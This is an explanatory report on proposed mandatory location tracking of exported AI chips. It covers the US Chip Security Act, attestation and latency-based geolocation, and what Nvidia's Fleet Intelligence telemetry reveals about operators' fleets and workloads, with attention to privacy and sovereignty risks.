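# Privacy, sovereignty and abuse risks of mandatory AI chip tracking

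## What is mandatory chip tracking, and who would see the results?

Mandatory chip tracking is a proposed condition on the export of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models in data centres. The seller or holder of an exported chip would have to show periodically that it is still in a country where the export rules allow it. The United States is close to adopting such a rule through a bill called the Chip Security Act, and the company with the most at stake is Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market. Supporters want tracking to catch smugglers. Many critics accept that smuggling happens but worry that the same system can also check on lawful chips.

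### Export controls and diversion

The US government restricts exports of AI chips to keep rival states, above all China, from building advanced AI on American hardware. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast argues that without some assurance about where exported chips go, they may end up with the Chinese armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the controls. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence from BIS, and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), says they cannot presume that BIS will grant one.

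Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export rules forbid. It usually starts with a legal sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country lawfully imports the chips, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months.

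Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats diversion as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown.

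The volume is unknown partly because a licence only states where a chip is supposed to go. Once the chip leaves port, BIS has to rely on paperwork, tips and inspections, and the paperwork may come from the people who are sending the chip elsewhere. The trail crosses several countries and companies, and BIS has few staff to follow it.

Even perfect location data would not show who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without moving any hardware. BIS addressed this separately in November 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), the new rule requires overseas data centres to have a US licence once they supply more than a set amount of processing power to firms headquartered in China. Enforcing the rule requires information about customers, which location checks cannot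 provide. This matters for privacy because the US government now has a reason to find out who uses chips as well as where they are.

### How a tracking system works

A tracking system needs an identity for each chip, a check of where the chip is, and a record to compare the result with.

The identity is a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into a protected part of the chip, the root of trust. The key should never leave it. To check a chip, another computer sends it a random number, which is new each time so that a cheat can't replay an old answer. The chip uses the key to compute a signature on that number, and anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. Such a signed statement is called an attestation. It can cover more than identity, for example which version of firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware)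 the chip is running. The key must stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could make a different machine pass for the chip. James Petrie, a compute security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key that location tracking would need, according to the company's documentation.

A signature carries no information about place, however. Satellite positioning is little help, since the signals do not reach through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The method that CSET rates most highly, together with physical inspections to follow up leads, works by timing. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known location, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and the message has to go out and come back, so:

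maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows at most 100 km of distance. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives its reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The reply must also be signed, because otherwise any computer in Kuala Lumpur could send it on the chip's behalf. The signature doesn't replace the response time, since the chip could send a signed reply from anywhere.

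The reply time gives only a maximum distance. Real cables take detours, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to compute the signature, so a chip is normally much nearer than the formula allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is close by, but a slow one is only weak evidence of where it is. If congestion stretches the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the circle grows to 3,000 km and takes in Shenzhen, even though the chip has not moved. The operator (the company or public body that owns or runs the chips) then has to explain a failed check, so the method burdens lawful users even if nobody abuses it.

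A chip's estimated location is useful only when compared with where the chip ought to be. Some organization therefore has to keep a registry that matches each chip to a holder and an approved site, and update it with every resale. The registry is more privacy-sensitive than the timed exchange because it may hold a name and a street address, while the exchange yields only a rough distance.

None of this looks very expensive. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. The choice of who runs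 the servers is more contentious, because it determines who sees the results.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to carry location verification and exporters to tell BIS about diversion (ExecutiveGov, 2025). Representative Bill Huizenga and colleagues from both parties introduced a House version. Huizenga also tried to add the measure to that year's defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but did not succeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to American Compass, a conservative think tank campaigning for it.

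The Chip Security Act's route into law is again the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July 2026 the Act was due to go into the Senate's version alongside two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the final approval the sponsors needed and that the text of the defence package could appear within days. As of the first week of December 2026, tracking is not yet US law, and the final wording is not public.

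The best available guide to mandatory chip tracking is the version in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill and dated 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. A resale from one Malaysian company to another would count. Covered products are those in the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them (3A090, 4A090 and some related entries), but only if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. Gaming cards, ordinary central processors, network switch chips and all chips inside the United States are excluded, so the whole burden and any risk would fall on data centres abroad.

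"Tracking" is a loose word for what the bill demands. The June text accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce deems reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that no diversion has taken place

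(An attestation in the second item is a company's declaration about its stock, not a signature from a chip.) Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and parties. This could produce a two-tier system. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt might satisfy the rule with a signed declaration, provided it keeps continuous control of the machines, while a German or Malaysian rival in the same city had to accept inspectors or electronic checks. Foreign governments are likely to notice that the text permits this outcome, even though it does not require it.

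### Who would see the results

Who sees the results depends on the tracking mechanism. If a company submits a declaration, BIS learns only that the company vouches for its chips. An auditor can see whatever is in the room, but only during the visit. Timed signals disclose less at each check, but the checks repeat indefinitely and more parties handle the results. The table shows where the results of one such check go after leaving the data centre.

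| Who | What a timed check shows them | What they might see as well, depending on the design |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When each check happens, and the traffic that leaves its network | The contents of the report, if the designers leave it readable |
| Vendor | The chip's identity, if the vendor verifies signatures | Location results and running measurements, if the vendor also collects the reports |
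| Landmark host | A network address, a time and a delay | The chip's identity, if the host verifies signatures itself |
| BIS | Failed checks, if the final rule requires reports of them | The location and current user of every covered chip abroad |
| Host government | Nothing automatically | Whatever its law can compel an operator or landmark host on its territory to hand over |

Most of the dispute concerns the right-hand column. If BIS hears only about failures, it may never notice an honest operator with a good network connection. But the June text would also let Commerce keep a record of every covered product, with its location and end-user, which would put the honest operator on file from the first day. In either case, BIS is unlikely to run the system alone. CBO expects the Act to add work for about ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That is too few people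 to monitor chips worldwide, so someone else would have to operate the servers and sift the results.

The chip vendor could see the results. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that from 30 November Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its monitoring software. CSET instead recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The June text directs Commerce to work out how the rules can apply in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, but does not give their governments access to the results.

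Critics' fears concern different points in this chain. The most direct is that lawful users will be monitored, since reports about their machines could disclose what they own and perhaps what they do with it. Another is remote disablement, in which someone stops or slows a chip from a distance without its operator's consent. Critics reason that a channel used to query a chip might also be used to control it. Chinese authorities raised security questions about Nvidia's chips in 2025 as the tracking bill was gaining support, and Nvidia replied that the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. The June text does not direct Commerce to require either. Critics worry that vendors could gain commercial control over customers, because the company that checks on a customer's chips also decides who gets the next shipment. They suspect that governments will collect locations to catch smugglers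 and later use them for other purposes. Outsiders might attack the system by stealing the registry or exploiting any new code the checks require.

The last fear is that tracking will drive away foreign buyers. This could happen even if all the other fears proved groundless, because a government that merely distrusts a tracked chip can order a different one. Transformer names Huawei as the likely beneficiary, though it judged in 2025 that Chinese suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale.

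## What does an identity and location report reveal about a legitimate operator?

A single report from a tracked chip shows only that a genuine AI chip of a certain model was running at a certain moment, probably within a hundred kilometres or so of a known server. But each chip reports repeatedly under the same identity, so over a few months the reports add up to a record of where a company keeps its chips, how many it has and when they go offline, even if nobody looks at what the chips compute.

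### The contents of a minimal report

A useful report needs about six things: a certificate unique to the chip, a fresh random number signed by the chip, measurements of the firmware, the network address, the time and the delay. The chip supplies the certificate, signature and measurements. The verifying server reads the address and records the time and delay itself. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of a verified attestation, has no field for location.

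The certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. It doesn't name the owner, but the vendor can look the chip up in its sales records. A stranger who sees one certificate learns only that the chip exists. Anyone who sees many reports can recognise chips they have seen before and count the distinct ones, which gives the size of the fleet.

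The random number reveals nothing, and the signature shows only that the chip was running and reachable at that moment. But signatures make a log hard to anonymise. If someone deletes the certificates but keeps the random numbers and signatures, anyone with the public keys can still identify each chip by trying keys until one verifies its signature.

Firmware measurements are hashes, short strings computed from the code the chip has loaded. The verifier compares them with the vendor's reference values. Nvidia's results also include the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is on. Even one such result can help an attacker, because someone who knows a machine's software versions knows which published vulnerabilities to try, as Ounsworth and Tschofenig point out in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (2026), an early draft for the body that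 sets internet standards. A series of results shows when the operator updates its machines and which ones it updates together. Chips that always change version on the same night probably have the same administrator. An optional field in Nvidia's list describes the links between a chip and its network switches, which a recipient could use to work out which chips form one machine. A location check needs none of this detail, only assurance that nobody has altered the firmware.

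A network address usually identifies the internet provider and sometimes the organisation that uses the line. Chips that share a block of addresses probably share a building, and a change of address suggests a move or a new provider. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the timing results with address databases, traces of the route messages take, and information from internet providers, which can narrow down a chip's location further than timing alone. An operator could hide its sites' addresses by sending all traffic through one distant gateway, but the detour would lengthen the measured delay and might make the location check fail.

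A single check shows that the chip was on at that time, but not whether it was busy. Over many checks, the first report shows when the chip was installed, a gap shows an outage or a move, and the last report shows when the chip was retired or sold. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* presents as an advantage the technique's ability to cover where "and even when" a chip is in use.

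A chip can be at most 100 km from a server for each millisecond a signal takes to get there and back. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document, would have several landmark servers send about 20 signals each and keep only the shortest delay, the one least affected by congestion. Each server's limit is a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Measurements from different days can also be combined. Suppose a chip's shortest delay is 2.4 milliseconds on a busy Monday, which puts it within 240 km, and 1.6 milliseconds on a quiet Sunday night, which puts it within 160 km. If the chip hasn't moved, it was within 160 km on Monday too. Repeated measurements improve the estimate until the only error left comes from indirect cable routes and the chip's processing time.

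### How separate reports become a map

Linkability is the ability to tell that two reports came from the same chip. Suppose one report comes from Johor on Monday and another from Bangkok on Friday. Separately, they reveal almost nothing. But anyone who can tell that the same chip sent both learns that its operator moved equipment from Malaysia to Thailand that week.

A fixed certificate makes it trivial to link a device's reports. Ounsworth and Tschofenig class public keys and certificate serial numbers as identifiers, which let recipients correlate a device's activity over time and share what they learn with each other. They also warn that ordinary details, such as firmware hashes and installed software, can together form a fingerprint that identifies one device, even if no single detail is unique. Nvidia's attestation results include a universal entity ID. *RFC 9711 EAT* (Lundblade, 2025),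 the internet standard for attestation tokens, includes the same field and has separate privacy sections on such identifiers and on location.

Removing the certificate may not always prevent reports from being linked. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising chips by their hardware characteristics, because a smuggler with physical access might extract a secret key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A minimal report contains no such fingerprint, but adding one to stop cheating would also make reports easier to link.

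Enforcement depends on the same inferences that worry lawful operators. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), on which the unsigned design builds, lists several things regulators could spot with location checks: large clusters of chips, chips that have moved since installation, and chips that have stopped reporting. In a log, a lawful transfer between two data centres looks like the start of a diversion until somebody asks about it. The unsigned design would also have operators report resales and decommissioning, and a registry would tie each chip's location to its ownership history, so the authorities would have the operator's explanation on file as well as the anomaly.

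### An example with 16,000 chips

In this illustrative example, a cloud company owns 16,000 AI chips. On day 1, it has 8,000 running at site A, 5,000 at site B and 1,000 at site C, with the other 2,000 still in crates. Every running chip reports once a day for 90 days. A daily check is realistic because Nvidia already offers daily integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use.

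If all 16,000 chips had reported every day for 90 days, the log would hold 1,440,000 reports. It holds 1,364,000, and the 76,000 missing reports are among the most informative.

| Day | What the log contains | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 certificates in groups of 8,000, 5,000 and 1,000 | The company has three sites of these sizes |
| 31 | 2,000 new certificates at site C | The company has tripled site C |
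| 50–54 | 1,000 certificates disappear from A for four days, then appear at B | The company has moved 1,000 chips from A to B |
| 70–71 | Nothing from the 6,000 chips now at B | Site B has had a power cut, a network fault or a planned shutdown |
| Throughout | About 18 certificates disappear for good, and new ones take their place | Chips fail at an ordinary rate |

The chips in crates account for 60,000 of the missing reports, the transfer for 4,000 and the silence at B for 12,000. The figure of 18 replacements is based on a published rate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of a data centre with 1,056 GPUs, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 16,000 chips would replace 72 a year, or 18 in 90 days. An observer who saw 100 replacements at one site could reasonably suspect trouble.

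The log records when the new chips started up but not when they arrived because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, a chip can't answer a check during shipping or storage. A power cut at B looks the same in the log as a broken cable, and the log lists no models, datasets or customers.

If the vendor collects the reports, it can reconstruct the whole table and attach the company's name to it. It doesn't need to infer the sites, because Fleet Intelligence lets users view their fleet by "compute zone", a group of machines in the same physical or cloud location. A vendor that sold the chips already knows some of this. But Avellar and Grunewald describe sales that pass through server builders, distributors and a diffuse network of resellers, so the vendor may not know who ended up with a particular chip. The reports would supply that information. They would also show that 2,000 chips sat unused for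 at least a month, which could embarrass a customer that was asking for more at the time.

A rival has no access to the log by default, but it might get some as a landmark host, because large cloud companies compete with neoclouds and also rent out the kind of servers that a tracking system needs. Even if the design hides the certificates from the host, the host still sees 8,000 checks a day from one block of addresses, 5,000 from another and 1,000 from a third. From that it can estimate the size of each site, date the expansion at C and notice the gap in checks from B. It also sees A shrink by 1,000 chips and B grow by 1,000 a few days later, though it can only guess that they are the same chips. The unsigned design doesn't hide the chips' identities from the host, since chip and landmark authenticate each other with certificates.

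An intelligence service could steal the log or compel a company under its jurisdiction to hand it over. It could also monitor network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of a check but not the fact that a machine contacts a landmark server every day. If the landmarks serve only AI chips, that contact reveals that there are AI chips at the address. The intelligence service can combine this with satellite photographs and planning records. A site with 8,000 chips needs more than 10 megawatts of power, so the building is hard to hide. The reports help to establish which building it is, how many chips it contains and when it is out of action.

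### Who could be harmed

O'Gara and colleagues mention trade secrets and harmful surveillance as reasons to limit what third parties can learn from such mechanisms. A cloud company's main concern is trade secrets, because its fleet size and rate of expansion are valuable to competitors, particularly while it is negotiating prices or raising money. A competitor that sees site C triple on day 31 knows that new capacity is about to reach the market and can cut its own prices first. A customer who learns of two silent days at site B may ask for compensation.

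Defence and government users face a greater risk than commercial operators, because the existence of a site may itself be secret. A commercial operator can tolerate outsiders knowing that it has a data centre near Frankfurt. But if a defence ministry's chips report from a region with no commercial data centres, a single report may reveal a secret site. A list of out-of-date firmware at that address would increase the harm.

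Tenants, who rent chips from the operator, may not know that the reports exist. When one tenant occupies an entire site, the operator's log also reveals information about that tenant's business. If an AI developer has announced that it trains its models at site C, competitors who see the log can infer that the 2,000 extra chips are part of its expansion. Tenants who share a site with many others are much harder to identify, since the log doesn't record who is using which chip.

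Personal privacy is rarely at stake. Ounsworth and Tschofenig observe that attestation normally describes a device or its software, and describes a person only when the device is tied to one. A chip in a rack with thousands of others may serve a million people without identifying any of them. Exceptions include a researcher who owns a single covered server and contact persons named in a registry. In this debate, "privacy" nearly always means the confidentiality of companies and governments, which is a legitimate interest but a weaker claim than an individual's right to be left alone.

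### Is coarse location data harmless?

Supporters of tracking have a serious case that these worries are overblown. In *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of objections to the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a timed check locates a chip only to within about 50 miles and does not reveal what models it trains or what data it processes. The group adds that operators already track every chip's power consumption and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. A rough location is trivial by comparison. The data would also stay with companies, which would contact the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

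Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that a timed check would disclose nothing about a customer's activity, "not even where exactly the chip is". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that such a check can confirm a location without sending any additional data. Avellar and Grunewald rate timed checks as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive". This comparison may be the supporters' best argument, because if the United States is going to check on exported chips somehow, an operator might well prefer a daily signal to an on-site inspection.

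The claim about workloads survives the example completely. None of the 1,364,000 reports contains anything about what a chip computed.

The location is also coarse, although estimates of the error vary. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method, with median errors below 10 km where landmark servers are very well placed. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) located internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. CSET's figure is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is too imprecise to tell neighbouring data centres apart reliably. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Slovenia. Around Frankfurt, a circle that size contains many data centres, and nobody could pick out site A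 from the delay alone.

But in the example, making the location vaguer changes almost nothing. The fleet size comes from counting certificates, the start-up date at C and the silence at B come from the timing of the reports, and the addresses sort the chips into sites. An observer who knew the locations only to within 1,000 km could still fill in every row of the table. Locating chips only to within 50 miles hides a site's street address, but only where there are other plausible buildings nearby, so it doesn't hide a large cluster in a remote area.

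The checks may not stay coarse either. IAPS sees clear advantages in making them as precise as possible, because regulators couldn't use them to find large clusters if the error exceeded several kilometres. It concedes in a footnote that finer locations may raise privacy and data sensitivity problems.

The June text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of every covered chip, so the assurance that data will stay with companies depends on how the department writes its rules. For secret sites, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill accepts audits and company certifications as alternatives to an electronic check. This meets the objection that many sensitive data centres have no internet connection, but an audit isn't necessarily more discreet. In the inspection procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator gives inspectors serial numbers and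 a plan of the facility or its racks before they arrive. A ministry might share these details with a trusted auditor but not with a foreign government. A company certification would disclose far less, where the rules allow one.

The argument that vendors already collect more than this holds only for an operator that has chosen to send Nvidia its running measurements, and only with respect to Nvidia. An operator that records its own chips' temperatures hasn't shared them with anyone. A landmark host or BIS would receive information it didn't have before, however much the vendor already knew. Foreign neoclouds also won't have a choice about Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. Its software sends Nvidia a stream of power, temperature and utilisation data, so these companies will have to share more than the minimal report that supporters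 of tracking defend.

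## What more does a vendor learn from chip monitoring software?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives the company a running record of each chip's identity and how heavily it is used. From that record, Nvidia can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one, how many chips the job uses, and when it starts and stops. Nvidia can't see the model or the data. A location check doesn't require any of this usage data.

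### From optional to required

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional maintenance service that customers would install themselves to find hotspots, power spikes and failing parts. Press coverage focused more on smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called it a possible deterrent, while TechSpot thought it would achieve little because operators could decline to take part.

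Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By early November it was reportedly no longer optional for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

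Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying, but points out that Nvidia hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit.

The early comments come from companies that won't bear the main burden. Lambda, an American neocloud that tried the software before its release, praised its alerts in Nvidia's launch post, but the requirement doesn't apply to American neoclouds. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois hardware supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules on remote access risked "vilifying an entire region". He was more pragmatic about Fleet Intelligence, saying that if promising to use it helps his customers get approval for GPUs, "we're going to do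 it". Many foreign operators will probably do the same, whatever they think of the monitoring.

### How the software works

Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* explains that an operator applies for access and Nvidia reviews the application. The operator then installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent presents an enrolment token, a kind of temporary password, and receives credentials for sending data to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the server appears on the operator's online dashboard one to five minutes later. From then on, the agent reads measurements from the chips and the server and streams them to Nvidia's cloud.

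The agent also collects a signed set of firmware measurements, as in a minimal report, to show that nobody has tampered with the chip. It forwards them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which, according to Nvidia, returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Its agent can also monitor the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. Version 1.4 added monitoring for Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, according to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. On these older chips, Nvidia has to rely on a serial number that software on the operator's own server reports, and a dishonest operator could rewrite that software to send false numbers. Honest operators of older chips still send Nvidia the same detailed telemetry as operators of newer ones, so they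 give up just as much privacy for a much weaker check.

How Nvidia works out a chip's location is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system uses server telemetry and communications latency, which suggests something like the timed exchange with a landmark server, but Nvidia's published list of what the agent collects doesn't include delay. Nvidia may well measure delay on its own servers, since they already exchange messages with the agent. The agent also reports the server's public network address, which is another clue to its location. Nvidia's enrolment instructions show that the operator supplies the "compute zone" label on the dashboard, so an operator could type "Kuala Lumpur" for a server in Shenzhen.

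### What Nvidia receives

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent gathers and gives a reason for each item. The agent sends details about the machine once, then again when something changes. These include the serial numbers of GPUs and disks, the server's name, its public and private network addresses, its software versions, when it last started and how full its disks are. The rest is telemetry, which the agent sends repeatedly and which covers power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, errors, the activity of different arithmetic units and the traffic between chips.

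Most of the reasons for collecting this data are convincing. Nvidia needs serial numbers to handle warranty claims, and a temperature record can explain why a chip has slowed down. The company says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, and such data doesn't contain a customer's prompts, training data or model. But some ordinary details can reveal more than their stated purpose requires. For example, a server's name is free text, and operators often name machines after the projects or customers that use them. If an operator calls a server "ministry-of-health-04", Nvidia learns the name of a tenant, which a location check would not have revealed.

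Telemetry is also kept for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Settings*, though the operator can change this period. A year of telemetry would cover several generations of a typical AI company's models.

### What telemetry can disclose about the work

Training and serving a model put different loads on chips. In training, thousands of chips process different pieces of data, exchange their results, update the model and repeat. Their activity and power draw rise and fall together, often for weeks. The load from serving depends on user demand, so it tends to be heavier by day than at night. To generate text, a chip must also read much of the model from memory repeatedly, which can keep the memory busy while many of the arithmetic units are idle.

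Nvidia's explanations nearly describe these differences, because engineers need to understand a job to speed it up. The table pairs some of the reasons Nvidia lists with what an outsider could learn from the same measurement.

| Measurement | Nvidia's reason for collecting it | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of integer tensor cores (units for AI arithmetic on whole numbers) | Tuning "quantized inference", the use of compressed models | The customer is probably serving a model |
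| Memory activity compared with arithmetic activity | Finding jobs that memory speed holds back | The chips may be generating text |
| Traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs | Measuring how heavily large jobs use the links | Chips whose traffic rises together probably share a job |
| Double-precision activity | Studying scientific computing | The customer may be running simulations |
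| Video encoder and decoder use | Sizing video services | The customer handles video |
| Total energy used | Accounting, including which tenants use the most | How large each tenant's jobs are and how long they last |

Telemetry could even give a rough size for a training run. Suppose that 8,000 chips at one site go to nearly full power within the same few minutes, stay there for 60 days with only short pauses, and then go idle together. That is very likely one large training run. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the telemetry shows its tensor cores active 40% of the time, then:

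total computation ≈ 8,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

AI developers often keep this figure secret because it gives competitors an idea of how capable the next model will be. The end date is also sensitive, since a release may follow within months. Sixty days of location checks on the same site would show that 8,000 chips were online, but not whether they were busy.

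These inferences can go wrong. Part of a reinforcement learning run looks like serving, because the model generates a lot of text before being updated on the results. The tensor-core figure measures active time, which doesn't convert exactly into useful arithmetic. Jobs are hard to tell apart at a site with hundreds of small tenants, although an observer with figures for each server can still separate tenants who rent whole machines. An operator could also disguise a job by running pointless calculations, though this would use a lot of extra electricity. Nvidia's list defines each metric but doesn't show how often someone could correctly identify an unfamiliar job from it. Telling busy chips from idle ones is trivial, and spotting a training run across thousands of chips is probably not much harder. But telemetry alone is very unlikely to show whether a model is for drug discovery or weapons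 design.

### Location verification and workload verification

Location verification establishes where a chip is, while workload verification establishes what it is computing, such as whether it is training a model above a certain size. Some proposals for governing AI depend on workload verification, and earlier bill language in Congress touched on it. But a regulator doesn't need it to discover that a chip has gone from Malaysia to China, which is a violation even if the chip is idle.

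Fleet Intelligence may sometimes also show Nvidia who is using a chip, which neither the chip's location nor its power draw reveals directly. BIS's November rule on remote access makes this information more important. Nvidia offers the service to cloud tenants as well as to operators. Since version 1.3, cloud providers have been able to set alerts on their tenants' machines, and Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains how a customer can share its data with its provider to speed up repairs. When a tenant enrols its rented servers under its own account, Nvidia can connect the tenant's name to particular chips and to how heavily it uses them.

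Fleet Intelligence could keep compliance and maintenance apart when it hands over results. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. A BIS auditor could accept a report like that as evidence of which chips an operator holds, without seeing a single power graph. (It would still need independent evidence of location, since the compute zones are only labels.)

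The separation doesn't exist at the earlier collection stage, where one agent gathers both the audit evidence and the maintenance telemetry and sends them to Nvidia. If BIS later wanted utilisation figures, Nvidia would already hold up to a year of history under the default setting, and wouldn't have to install anything or ask operators to start recording. Version 1.6 also made all Fleet Intelligence data available through an interface for other software, so passing the telemetry on would take little engineering.

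Nvidia could avoid this problem without giving up location checks. Nvidia (2026) documents an offline mode in which the agent writes its measurements to local files, and code that lets operators turn components on or off. Operators can also diagnose faults locally with an older Nvidia tool, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Neoclouds could therefore send only what an audit requires and keep the maintenance data themselves. They would lose some convenience and perhaps some early warnings of failure, but that would be their choice. Nvidia's November announcement gives only identity and location as the purpose of the requirement, so a reduced version ought to satisfy it. The announcement doesn't specify which components a neocloud must leave on.

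### Consent, code audits and Nvidia's servers

Nvidia originally gave assurances that customers would choose whether to install the agent, that they would manage its data and that the agent would be read-only. The requirement weakens the first assurance most. A foreign neocloud will still install the software itself, but a company whose whole business depends on Nvidia can hardly refuse. The neocloud's tenants may have even less say, because an operator can install the agent on servers it manages without consulting them.

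The claim that the agent only reads is easier to check because Nvidia has published the source code. A competent reviewer could find code that copied a customer's files or changed a chip's settings. Nvidia also gives a reason for every measurement it collects, which few vendors do and which makes the review easier. An operator can have the agent write a sample of its output locally to see exactly what it collects.

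The published code doesn't cover everything on the server, though. The agent gets many of its readings from DCGM, which Nvidia calls open source in its launch post. But in a copy of the installation guide, Nvidia requires a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name. A reviewer can therefore see what the agent does with those readings but perhaps not every step that produced them. The gap is fairly small, since anyone who runs Nvidia's chips already has to trust its firmware.

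Customers can verify much less about what happens after the data reaches Nvidia. They can't learn from the agent's code which Nvidia employees can search the telemetry, whether the company combines it with sales records, or what pattern would lead it to alert BIS. If Nvidia's own servers estimate location from network delay, a customer can't inspect that calculation either, even though an error could put the customer's supply of chips at risk. The operator can shorten the retention period but can't confirm that Nvidia has deleted every copy.

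Nvidia plans to gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all its customers and use them to predict which chips will fail. This would help operators, who lose money when a chip fails mid-job. But the monitoring agent sends serial numbers and server names along with its telemetry, so anonymity depends on what Nvidia removes afterwards. An auditor would need access to Nvidia's systems to check this.

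## Can a tracked chip be switched off from afar?

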